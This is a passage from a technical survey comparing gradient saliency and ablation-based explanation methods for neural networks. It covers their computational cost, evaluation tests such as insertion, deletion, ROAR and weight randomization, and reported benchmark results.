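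Under those conditions, the two methods have the same strengths and faults. With σ = 0.1, C-LIME would also remove the ripple from the example function and give the saturated input a score of zero. Agarwal and colleagues show that both expected maps are stable. When the input moves a short distance, the map changes by at most that distance multiplied by G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient of the network. More noise lowers this limit, and the number of inputs doesn't affect it.

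The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for C-LIME, where d is the number of inputs. SmoothGrad gets all d derivatives from each backward pass, but C-LIME fits a linear model with d coefficients, which take at least d forward passes to determine. An ordinary colour image has 150,528 values, so C-LIME would need more than 150,000 forward passes to determine its scores uniquely. In experiments on synthetic, online shopping and finance data, both methods converged with far fewer samples than the guarantees require, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

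## How much computation each method needs

Running the network takes most of the time in both families of methods, so the forward pass is a convenient unit of computation. A plain gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass requires a small multiple of the forward pass's computation, however many inputs the network has. Ablation takes one forward pass for each part removed, plus one for the intact input.

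### Counting passes

When a layer turns n numbers into m numbers by multiplying them by an n × m table of weights, the forward pass takes n × m multiplications. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives for the layer's m outputs by the same table to get the derivatives for its n inputs, which takes another n × m multiplications. Training also requires derivatives for the weights, which take n × m more, so a backward pass in training takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The counts below use that figure. An explanation doesn't require the weight derivatives, so software that skips them can reduce the backward pass to roughly the computation of one forward pass.

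Gradient saliency needs little computation because backpropagation starts from the output, which is a single class score, and so carries only one list of derivatives from layer to layer. This is called reverse-mode differentiation. Starting from the input would give the same derivatives but would take a separate pass for each input value, or 150,528 passes for a 224 × 224 colour image. A larger image makes both the forward and the backward pass slower, but the ratio between them stays about the same.

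Ablation resembles the calculation that starts from the input, because covering a patch creates a new image that the network has to process from the first layer. The table gives the counts for one 224 × 224 image and one class.

| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 |
| Ablation, 14 × 14 grid of patches | 197 forward | 197 |
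| Integrated gradients, 200 steps | 200 forward, 200 backward | 600 |
| Occlusion, 35 × 35 square moved one pixel at a time | 36,101 forward | 36,101 |
| Ablation, single pixels | 50,177 forward | 50,177 |

How much computation occlusion needs depends mainly on how far the square moves at each step. A 35 × 35 square that stays inside the image has 190 positions in each direction if it moves one pixel at a time, but only 28 if it moves seven. The larger step reduces the number of forward passes from 36,101 to 785.

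The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, a software library for explaining PyTorch models, gives formulas that match these counts. Computing exact Shapley values for 196 patches is infeasible because there are about 10⁵⁹ possible combinations. Adding the patches one by one in 25 random orders would give an estimate in about 4,900 forward passes.

Gradient methods work only on differentiable models, while ablation works on any model (Captum). A user who can only send inputs to a model over the internet and read its outputs has to use ablation, however much computation it needs.

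### The cost of a clean gradient map

A plain gradient takes about 1/66 of the computation needed to ablate a 14 × 14 grid, but removing the gradient's noise with SmoothGrad eliminates most of that advantage. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, call ablation very computationally intensive because it needs many passes, but SmoothGrad also needs a forward and a backward pass for every noisy copy of the input. Fifty copies take 150 units of computation, compared with 197 for the grid, and 66 copies would take slightly more than the grid. If the software skips the weight derivatives, 50 copies take about 100 units.

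However, SmoothGrad scores all 50,176 pixels, while the ablation grid gives only 196 scores. An ablation map with a score for every pixel would take over 300 times as much computation as the SmoothGrad map. Someone who only needs to know which part of the photograph mattered doesn't need the extra detail, and for that purpose the two methods need about the same amount of computation.

Once a developer has chosen the cut-off, the filtering method of Muzellec and colleagues still takes only about 3 units of computation per image.

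Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, also found SmoothGrad much slower than plain gradients. They timed the whole process of tuning explanation methods so that the maps would reveal less about the training data. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients took almost no time compared with SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME. Integrated gradients should take as long as SmoothGrad with the same number of samples, because both need the same number of passes, so some of this difference probably comes from the settings or the software.

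### Sampling error with random masks

Ablating a fixed grid gives the same map every time, but methods that use random masks have a sampling error. RISE scores a pixel λ as

S(λ) = (1/pN) Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ),

where N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(λ) is how visible the pixel is under mask i, p is the average visibility, and x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image. This is an average of N independent random terms, so its standard error is the standard deviation of one term divided by √N. Halving the error takes four times as many masks, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

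Suppose each mask shows or hides every patch independently with probability 0.5, and the class score for the masked images averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two patches that matter equally should have the same RISE score, but with N masks the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.76/√N, which is 0.034 for 500 masks and 0.014 for 3,000. Differences smaller than this standard error are mostly due to chance, and they look like noise on a map.

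Most of the error in this example comes from the average score rather than from variation in the score. If the user subtracts the average from every class score before applying the formula, the expected difference between patches stays the same, but its standard error falls to 0.28/√N. This reduces the error as much as using seven times as many masks would, without any more runs of the network.

Random masks usually need more runs than a coarse grid, but they test each patch with many different combinations of the other patches hidden. They can therefore detect inputs that substitute for each other, such as those of the function g in the first section. Ablating one part at a time misses such inputs.

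### When one gradient is not enough

Gradient saliency loses its computational advantage over ablation when a user wants a separate map for each of many outputs. A forward pass computes all of a network's outputs at once, so each ablated image provides a score for every class. A backward pass starts from a single output, so each map needs its own. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, ablation on a 14 × 14 grid produces all 1,000 maps from the same 197 forward passes. The gradient method can share one forward pass but needs 1,000 backward passes, which is equivalent to 2,001 forward passes in total if each backward pass counts as two.

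The difference matters most for models that write text about an image. Once the text exists, the model can process all of it in one forward pass and give the probability of each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Removing one region of the image and repeating that pass shows how much the region mattered to every token. With K regions and T tokens, the results fill a table of K × T scores. Ablation fills one row of the table per forward pass, and a backward pass fills one column. The costs are therefore

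- K + 1 for ablation
- 2T + 1 for gradients.

Gradients need more computation than ablation once the number of tokens, T, exceeds half the number of regions, K. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,000 tokens and 50 regions as a typical case for models that reason at length about a picture. In that case, ablation needs 51 units of computation and separate gradients for each token need 4,001. The formula somewhat overstates the figure for gradients, because the backward pass is shorter for early tokens, which depend on less text, but gradients would still need more computation than ablation if the figure were halved.

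If a single map for the whole text is enough, the user can add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens and run one backward pass from the sum. This takes 3 units of computation, again much less than ablation, but the map no longer shows which token depended on which region. A compromise is to make one map for each step of the reasoning. With 50 regions, gradients need less computation than ablation for up to 24 steps, the same amount at 25, and more beyond that.

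Kang and colleagues also measured running times in their work on a small trained estimator that avoids both kinds of computation. Their ablation makes the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on other parts of the input, ignore one region of the image. The region's score is the resulting drop in a token's log-probability. This method took an average of 150 milliseconds per token, according to an appendix. Plain input gradients took nearly twice as long, at 280 milliseconds per token on one of the four models and between 252 and 305 milliseconds across all four.

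The formula for a finished text only partly explains this result. Kang and colleagues describe ablation as needing several forward passes for each new token, which by a simple count should take more computation than one backward pass. A likely reason ablation was still faster is that a model can store its results for earlier tokens, so a forward pass for one new token is short, while a backward pass to the image has to go through all the earlier text. Another gradient method in the same appendix, LibraGrad, took only 12 milliseconds per token. It removes and rescales some of the backward paths, which seems unlikely to make a gradient 23 times faster, so differences in the software or in what was timed may also have affected the results. The measurements support the claim that ablation can be faster than a gradient, but they don't reliably show how much faster.

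### Memory, batching and waiting time

A gradient needs more memory than a forward pass. The backward pass through each layer uses values from the forward pass, such as which ReLUs were on, so the program stores the results of every layer. Ablation uses only forward passes, so it can discard a layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. If a network has 50 layers that each produce a million four-byte numbers, a gradient requires about 200 megabytes per image and a forward pass about 8. A program can save memory by storing only some of the layers' results and recomputing the others during the backward pass. This adds up to one forward pass of computation, so a plain gradient would take up to 4 units instead of 3.

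Ablation uses more memory when it processes many altered copies of an image at once. Captum lets the user set the number of copies per call, and memory use grows in proportion to that number. SmoothGrad can also process its copies in batches, but each copy needs more memory than in ablation because SmoothGrad computes gradients. Long texts also increase memory use, and one of the existing methods that Kang and colleagues tested ran out of memory on them.

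Counting passes can greatly overstate how long ablation takes, because the altered images don't depend on one another and can be processed in a batch. A graphics processor that handles one small image at a time leaves most of its capacity unused, so it may process ten images almost as quickly as one. A plain gradient for one image can't use this spare capacity as easily, because the backward pass must wait for the forward pass and each layer must wait for the one before it.

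Suppose a processor takes 5 milliseconds for a single forward pass but completes 1,000 passes per second in large batches, and that SmoothGrad's copies also run in large batches. The table shows the latency that would result from the pass counts, and the throughput when many images are waiting.

| Method | Latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 15 ms | 333 per second |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 150 ms | 6.7 per second |
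| Ablation, 14 × 14 grid | 197 ms | 5.1 per second |

Ablation has about 13 times the latency of a plain gradient, but its throughput is 66 times lower. Batching shortens the wait for one image by using idle capacity, and a long queue of images leaves none. Pass counts are therefore the better comparison for explaining a million stored images, but timing both methods on the actual machine is better for a single explanation. More processors would also speed up ablation of a single image. Four could divide the 197 runs and finish in about 50 milliseconds, whereas a single gradient is harder to divide.

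### Running times on Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured how much quality ablation loses when time is limited. They trained networks to play four Atari games and tested 4,918 combinations of settings for five ablation methods, timing all of them on the same graphics processor. For the final comparison, they used each method's best combination among those that took at most three seconds per map.

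They ranked the settings with an insertion test on ten Pac-Man game states. The test starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important. After each step, it records the network's output for the action that the network chose on the full screen. A good map ranks the decisive pixels high, so the output rises quickly and the area under its curve is large.

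Huber and colleagues ran the test with a black cover and with a cover of random values, and averaged the two areas. They did this for two outputs, the estimated value of the situation and the advantage of the chosen action over the alternatives. They standardised both results, expressing each as a number of standard deviations from the average, and added them. The total has no natural unit, so a score of 6 isn't twice as good as a score of 3.

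Occlusion with a black square took 10.94 seconds and scored 6.76 with a patch size of 1 pixel, but took 2.80 seconds and scored 2.33 with a patch size of 2 pixels. The three-second limit ruled out the best setting. The table shows the same comparison for all the methods. Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and SARFA measures how much a change affects the chosen action in particular. The three versions of LIME use different algorithms to divide the screen into regions.

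| Method | Best score | Time (s) | Best score within 3 s | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6.76 | 10.94 | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 3.08 | 5.79 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| SARFA | 7.03 | 12.05 | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| RISE | 3.21 | 5.09 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 6.24 | 11.38 | 4.23 | 2.75 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 4.35 | 10.73 | 2.55 | 1.71 |
| LIME, SLIC | 3.99 | 3.13 | 3.86 | 2.08 |

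Huber and colleagues do not say whether they standardised the scores across all methods or within each one, so it is safer to compare scores within a row than between rows. The time limit lowered the scores of occlusion and SARFA the most, because their best settings changed one tiny area at a time. The scores of RISE and the SLIC version of LIME fell only a little. RISE's best setting used 3,000 masks, but a setting with 1,000 masks and some other changes scored only about half a point lower and took less than a third of the time. This is unsurprising, since by the square-root law the last 2,000 masks reduce the sampling error by only about 40 per cent.

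The quality of an occlusion map also depended on the colour used to fill each patch, which doesn't affect the running time. With patches of 1 pixel, changing the fill from black to grey lowered the score from 6.76 to 3.44, three quarters of the loss from doubling the patch size. The scores come from only ten states of one game, and half of the test used a black cover, which may favour maps made with black patches.

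The times for occlusion agree well with the pass counts. The game screen has 84 × 84 pixels, so patches that don't overlap take 7,056 passes at size 1 and 1,764 at size 2, which works out to about 1.6 milliseconds per pass at either size. Noise Sensitivity took about 3.3 milliseconds per pass with the same network, so blurring the image evidently took about as long as running the network. LIME also took time for steps other than running the network. With 3,000 altered screens, the best SLIC setting took 3.13 seconds and the best Felzenszwalb setting took 10.73. Huber and colleagues found that LIME's running time depended strongly on the number of regions. With a network this small, work other than the passes themselves can take up more than half of the total time.

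### Faster forms of ablation

The simplest way to make ablation faster is to remove fewer parts. Kang and colleagues use a separate vision network to group similar image patches into regions. A typical photograph in their tests had 48 regions and a typical screenshot or chart had 75, so ablation would take 49 or 76 forward passes. The vision network adds about 45 milliseconds per image. The regions follow the outlines of objects better than a grid does, but very small objects and fine text may be merged into a larger region.

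Ablation can also start with large squares and divide only the important ones. Ablating each square of a 7 × 7 grid on a 224 × 224 image takes 49 runs. Dividing the five squares with the largest effects into 16 smaller ones each and testing those takes another 80. The total is 130, including one run on the intact image, compared with 785 for testing all the small squares. This method can miss a small patch of evidence for the class if the same large square also contains evidence against it, since the two effects may cancel.

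When ablating parts of an image in a convolutional network, a program can reuse some of the values it computed for the original image. Covering a patch changes only the nearby values in the early layers, so the program can recompute those and keep the rest. The changed area grows from layer to layer, which limits how much computation this saves in deep networks.

Ablation takes more computation on video than on still images, because each patch has a position in time as well as in space. A patch that stays in one place also stops covering an object that moves. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) make the patch follow the motion.

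1. Place a grid of points on the first frame, with a square around each point.
2. Estimate how the picture moves from frame to frame, and move each point and its square along with it.
3. Combine each square's track with the three tracks whose motion is most similar, so that one mask can cover several parts of a moving object.
4. Run the network once for each mask, with the masked parts of the video removed, and combine the results into a map.

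With points every 8 pixels on a 112 × 112 video, the method needs 196 masks. A faster version estimates the effect of each mask from a single gradient. It multiplies the gradient by the change that the mask would make to each pixel and adds up the products. This takes one forward and one backward pass for any number of masks. Uchiyama and colleagues measured these times per video on a convolutional network.

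| Method | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.021 |
| Adaptive occlusion, 196 masks, estimated from the gradient | 0.302 |
| Adaptive occlusion, 196 masks | 0.728 |
| Adaptive occlusion, 784 masks, estimated from the gradient | 1.028 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.256 |
| Adaptive occlusion, 784 masks | 2.548 |
| Plain occlusion with a fixed block | 4.759 |

SmoothGrad took three times as long as adaptive occlusion with 196 masks, so a denoised gradient can be slower than coarse ablation in practice as well as in theory. The ratio depends on the number of noisy copies, which Uchiyama and colleagues do not report. Grad-CAM was by far the fastest method, but its map for this network had only 4 × 4 cells.

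The estimated version saved less time than its number of passes would suggest. It runs the network once forwards and once backwards whether there are 196 masks or 784, yet its time rose from 0.302 to 1.028 seconds. Each additional mask added about 1.2 milliseconds, presumably for tracking the motion, building the masks and working out the fill values. This other work takes most of the time when the network runs only once in each direction.

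The estimate also reduces the computation needed to test several fill values. Ordinarily, averaging over ten random fills takes ten times as many runs as using one. The estimated effect is proportional to the change in each pixel, so the average estimated effect of many fills equals the estimated effect of the average fill, which takes only one calculation.

However, the estimate has the same weakness as a plain gradient, because it assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate as the mask removes part of the input. For the example function f from the first section, it gives 0 for x₁ and about 4.8 for x₂, but the true removal effects are 1 and −0.03.

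The loss was much smaller on real networks. Uchiyama and colleagues scored each map by taking its result on an insertion test and subtracting its result on a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first. On two convolutional networks and two collections of videos, the estimated version scored 9 to 17 per cent lower than full adaptive occlusion. It still beat plain occlusion on one collection but did worse on the other. On two networks with different designs, one of them a transformer, the estimated version scored slightly higher than the full one. Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that this is because gradients emphasise edges and these networks rely more on edges.

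## Tests of whether the maps are right

No one has an independent record of which pixels a large network used, so researchers test saliency maps indirectly. Most tests alter the image where the map has high scores and measure how the output changes. Others retrain the network without the highlighted inputs, replace its weights with random numbers, or use a task whose important inputs researchers already know.

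### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests together with RISE. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability soon falls, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test from the previous section restores the pixels in the same order, so there a good map gives a large area. If c(i) is the class probability after i of the d pixels, the area in either test is

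AUC = (1/d) Σ c(i).

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the usual convention of replacing deleted pixels with zeros and starting insertion from a blurred copy of the image. Both tests use only the map's ranking of the pixels, so a map that exaggerates the top pixel's importance a thousandfold gets the same result as one with the right proportions.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the name "deletion" for a different procedure, which removes the least relevant pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the fill value is the same, this is the insertion test run backwards and adds no new information. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

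A more serious flaw is that a partly removed image is unlike any in the training data. The class probability may fall because the removed pixels were evidence for the class, or because the network was never trained on such images. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) concludes that this mismatch makes scores unreliable, and that poor maps often rank above better ones as a result.

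### Scores on ImageNet

Muzellec and colleagues compared gradient and ablation methods on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. Their faithfulness score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. The table shows their results for ResNet50 with and without FORGrad, their method that filters out high frequencies. The times are for 100 unfiltered maps.

| Method | Score | Score after filtering | Time (s) |
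|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.34 | 8.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 5.24 |
| Occlusion | 0.17 | – | 368 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | – | 456 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | – | 578 |
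| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

Guided backpropagation also sets negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass. SmoothGrad averages its noisy gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance and SquareGrad averages their squares. HSIC and Sobol hide many regions at once, as RISE does, but score the regions with different statistics.

RISE scored more than twice as high as the plain gradient but took about 800 times as long. The other two methods that hide many regions at once also beat most of the unfiltered gradient methods. Occlusion, which covers only one patch at a time, took 470 times as long as the plain gradient but scored about the same (0.17, or 0.20 in another table of the paper).

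Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37, higher than every ablation method except RISE, which took about 13 times as long. It raised the plain gradient's score by 0.09 and took a tenth of a second per hundred images. VarGrad and SquareGrad, which already scored 0.36, did not improve.

The results were less clear for other networks. On ConvNeXt, every method scored poorly, with RISE best at 0.13. Filtering raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered that of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. On ViT, integrated gradients scored 0.19 without the filter and 0.21 with it, the highest score, just ahead of HSIC at 0.20. Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise this score, although on separate images, so some of the improvement may come from tuning the filter to the measure used to judge it.

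Their second measure, μFidelity, replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the class score drops most for the sets that the map ranks as important. RISE, the best method on the first measure, was the worst on this one, with 0.34 against 0.40 for the plain gradient and 0.47 for HSIC and Sobol. To look for bias, Muzellec and colleagues scored 1,000 random maps with a single soft blob in a random place and 1,000 with the same values scattered over the image.

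| Map | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.140 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.310 |

A scattered map with no information about the network scored nearly as well on μFidelity as RISE. Muzellec and colleagues concluded that μFidelity favours high frequencies but that their combined faithfulness score shows no apparent bias. However, the deletion scores do show a bias. Scattering the pixels lowered the deletion area from 0.205 to 0.138, most of the way to the plain gradient's 0.127. This is probably because thousands of isolated holes spoil the texture of the whole image, while one solid hole leaves the rest intact.

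### Does deletion favour ablation?

A deletion test replaces pixels and measures the fall in the output. Ablation makes its maps the same way, so it might score well just because the test repeats its measurement. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point about Value Zeroing, an ablation method for language models. In theory, no other method should beat Value Zeroing in a test that measures the change in probability after zeroing. The paper records changes in the predicted class instead, which may weaken the advantage.

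A similar effect occurs elsewhere. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) included a test that uses adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an image that alter the prediction. Greedy-AS, which makes its maps with the same attack, had the best score on ImageNet but the lowest insertion score of the eleven methods.

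Yet deletion scores in published comparisons usually favour gradients. The table combines results from Fel and colleagues with those from Zhang and McMillan's *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). Both groups used ImageNet and the convolutional network VGG16, but Fel and colleagues filled the deleted parts of each image with random values, while Zhang and McMillan used zeros.

| Method | Deletion, Fel et al. | Insertion, Fel et al. | Deletion, Zhang and McMillan | Insertion, Zhang and McMillan |
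|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.210 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.339 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.102 | 0.453 |
| RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.103 | 0.431 |
| Occlusion | 0.100 | 0.266 | – | – |

All three methods that produce pixel-level gradient maps beat RISE on deletion, where lower is better, and lost to it on insertion. RISE and occlusion did not win on deletion even though they hide parts of the image, as the test does. This similarity probably helps them less than scattered pixels help the gradient maps, so a good deletion score is weak evidence that a speckled map is right.

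One-at-a-time ablation removes each part from the intact image, while the deletion test removes parts cumulatively, so their results can differ. If a classifier needs only one of a car's two wheels, as in the first section's example, ablation ranks both low. The deletion test then removes them late, and the map scores badly. The two procedures are certain to agree only if the effects of the parts are additive.

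Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that even for linear models, where effects do add up, which method scores best depends on the fill value. If the test sets removed inputs to zero, occlusion, RISE, gradient times input and integrated gradients all rank the inputs in the best possible order. If it adds uniform random noise to them instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order. In the first section's model of two investments, the first matters more when the fill is zero because it has the larger removal effect, but the second matters more when the test adds the same random amount to either, because it has the larger derivative.

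The deletion test can therefore favour ablation, but only when the test and the method replace removed inputs in the same way. Under that condition it favours some gradient methods equally. In Zhang and McMillan's results, integrated gradients had by far the lowest deletion area with a zero fill, as the theorem would predict for a linear model. But it also had the lowest, and therefore worst, insertion score, although under the theorem the same methods should do best on both tests. A deep network is evidently too far from linear for the whole theorem to apply.

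### How much the fill value matters

The choice of fill can reverse the result of a deletion test, as the example function from the first section shows. For f = min(x₁, 1) + 0.1 sin(100 x₂) at (2, 0.5), gradient saliency ranks x₂ first, and ablation with a fill of 0 ranks x₁ first. A deletion test with a fill of 0 gives outputs of 1.00 and 0 for the gradient's order and −0.03 and 0 for ablation's, so ablation does much better. With a fill of 1, the same orders give 0.95 and 0.95 for the gradient and 0.97 and 0.95 for ablation. The gradient now does slightly better, because replacing x₁ with 1 doesn't change the output.

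Picard and colleagues found similar reversals on a real network. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried various fills, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that suited a favoured method. They saw the same instability on a vision transformer.

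Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues do not consider this a sign of reliability. They measured how unusual each altered image was to the network by its distance, in the network's internal features, from the nearest normal image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, whereas 80 per cent of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. An insertion test starts with only fill, so maps score well mainly by making the image recognisable in as few steps as possible.

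A good fill for the ablated parts of an image would remove information and keep the image natural. None of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and the network confidently predicted a class for most images made entirely of fill. They propose computing a fill image for each network that makes its second-to-last layer output zeros. This improved the trade-off between the two goals but did not eliminate it.

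Transformers can do without a fill, because they process an image as separate patches and can ignore some of them, a method called attention masking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared attention masking with several fills on breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, always had the best deletion scores, but which of them came first depended on the replacement. With attention masking, which the paper adopted as the most principled choice, Grad-CAM led on both deletion and insertion, although Gradient Attention Rollout still came first on a variant of the deletion score.

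### Ablation on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because they felt it was too similar to how ablation makes its maps. They ran the insertion test on 1,000 states from each of four games, using the settings they had selected under the three-second limit. As before, they measured the value of the situation and the advantage of the chosen action, each with a black and a random fill. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man.

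| Method | Value, black | Value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black) | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity (blur) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME, SLIC | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

No method did well on every measure. Occlusion was best at finding what determined the value of the situation when the test used a black fill, but it did worse than a random map when the fill was random. On Frostbite and Space Invaders with a random fill, random maps beat every method at finding what determined the advantage. On Breakout, unlike the other games, the versions of LIME did best on most measures.

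The fill used to make each map explained much of this pattern. When Huber and colleagues changed occlusion's square from black to grey, its Pac-Man score for value under the random fill rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its scores under the black fill fell to about the level of a random map. SARFA showed the same reversal when they switched it to blurring. Insertion also depends on the fill, so leaving out the deletion test had not removed the advantage of methods whose fill matched the test's.

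Blur was no less sensitive to this problem, and it suited the random fill but not the black one. They had expected it to be less sensitive because Greydanus and colleagues chose it to avoid an arbitrary colour. RISE came closest to working under both fills, but scored well below occlusion or SARFA with a matching fill.

Some of the differences between methods arise because they measure different things. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted the game score on the screen, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but is little help in choosing a move. SARFA isolates the effect on the chosen action, so it may be correct to leave the score out.

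### Retraining and more natural fills

A network that has never seen an image with holes may react to the holes themselves. To address this, Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a new network on the altered data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used a version of ROAR for tabular data.

1. Compute the scores of every training example and average them into one ranking of the features.
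2. Replace the top 5 per cent of features with their average values, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the features removed.
5. Calculate the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means that the ranking found features that the new models could not do without.

Katakam compared five methods on predicting income from census data and on predicting credit card defaults. The areas ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 for income and from 0.374 to 0.383 for defaults. Integrated gradients came first on income and LIME on defaults. Katakam concluded that all five methods found comparably important features.

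Dividing the areas by the range of removal, 0.5, gives average accuracies of about 79 to 80 per cent for income, compared with 81.5 per cent with all the features. For defaults, the averages were 75 to 77 per cent, compared with 77.4. Removing the supposedly most important features reduced accuracy so little that the test could show only small differences between the methods.

Retraining is a likely reason, because a new model can learn to use whatever features remain. Its accuracy may hold up even if the original model relied entirely on the removed ones. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information the data lose when certain features are removed, rather than which features an existing model used. It also requires training a new model for every method and removal level, which is slow for large networks.

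Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias", in 2022. It keeps the original network and makes the fill harder to notice. A plain fill can reveal what was removed through its outline, since a black hole in the shape of a bird still suggests a bird. ROAD uses noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* applies ROAD by removing the most relevant pixels first in one run and the least relevant first in another.

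Imputation also creates a bias, roughly the opposite of the one in ordinary deletion. An isolated missing pixel is easier to reconstruct from its neighbours than the middle of a large missing region. Removing the highest-ranked pixels of a speckled map should therefore destroy less information under ROAD than removing a solid patch of the same size. A speckled map may score better than a smooth one on one test and worse on the other.

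### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) altered the network instead of the image. Huber and colleagues describe the test as replacing the output layer's weights with random values and computing a new map, then doing the same for each layer below in turn, down to the input. A map that reflects what the network learned should change considerably along the way. If it stays the same, it cannot explain the learned weights.

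Guided backpropagation failed this test. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) reports that Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the method partly reconstructs the image, much like an edge detector, which needs no trained model. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the edges of objects.

Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for networks that play games. In their experiments, the maps changed with how well a network had been trained. The researchers also used guided backpropagation to find two programming errors. The errors were not apparent from the network's scores of 3,000 to 3,500 points, whereas the maps showed strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates the value of a situation.

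Those observations show that the maps depend somewhat on the weights, but not that they depend enough on the last layers, which determine the action or class. A method can reveal that a network is badly broken and still produce almost the same map for two different decisions by a working network.

Huber and colleagues ran the randomization test on ablation methods, which they believed no one had done before. They used the same 1,000 states per game and three measures of similarity to compare the maps. Most methods were about as sensitive to the weights as the best gradient methods had been in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. The maps from Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method, changed very little when they randomized the output layer.

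Replacing the blur in Noise Sensitivity with black circles hardly affected the result, but changing the formula for the score did. The original formula adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions, while occlusion uses only the output for the chosen action. With occlusion's formula, Noise Sensitivity responded strongly to the output layer. Huber and colleagues suggest that the original formula detects a general disturbance of the outputs, which occurs even when the weights that distinguish the actions are random.

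A method can also fail the test for the wrong reason. LIME did well on two of the three measures, but its maps stayed very similar on the third, which compares the edges in two maps. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, and it used the same regions before and after the randomization, so the edges stayed in place whatever the scores were.

Passing the test is little evidence that a method's maps are good, because a map could change completely with the weights and still be wrong every time. Huber and colleagues use the test to identify methods that don't work at all, and they did not tune any settings on it. Muzellec and colleagues found that FORGrad did not change the outcome, since methods that failed before filtering also failed after it.

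### Tasks with a known answer

Some researchers build a task in which they know in advance which inputs matter. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control a red agent in a room of 8 × 8 squares. The agent has to pick up a green object and avoid a yellow one and a blue one. The trained network succeeded every time.

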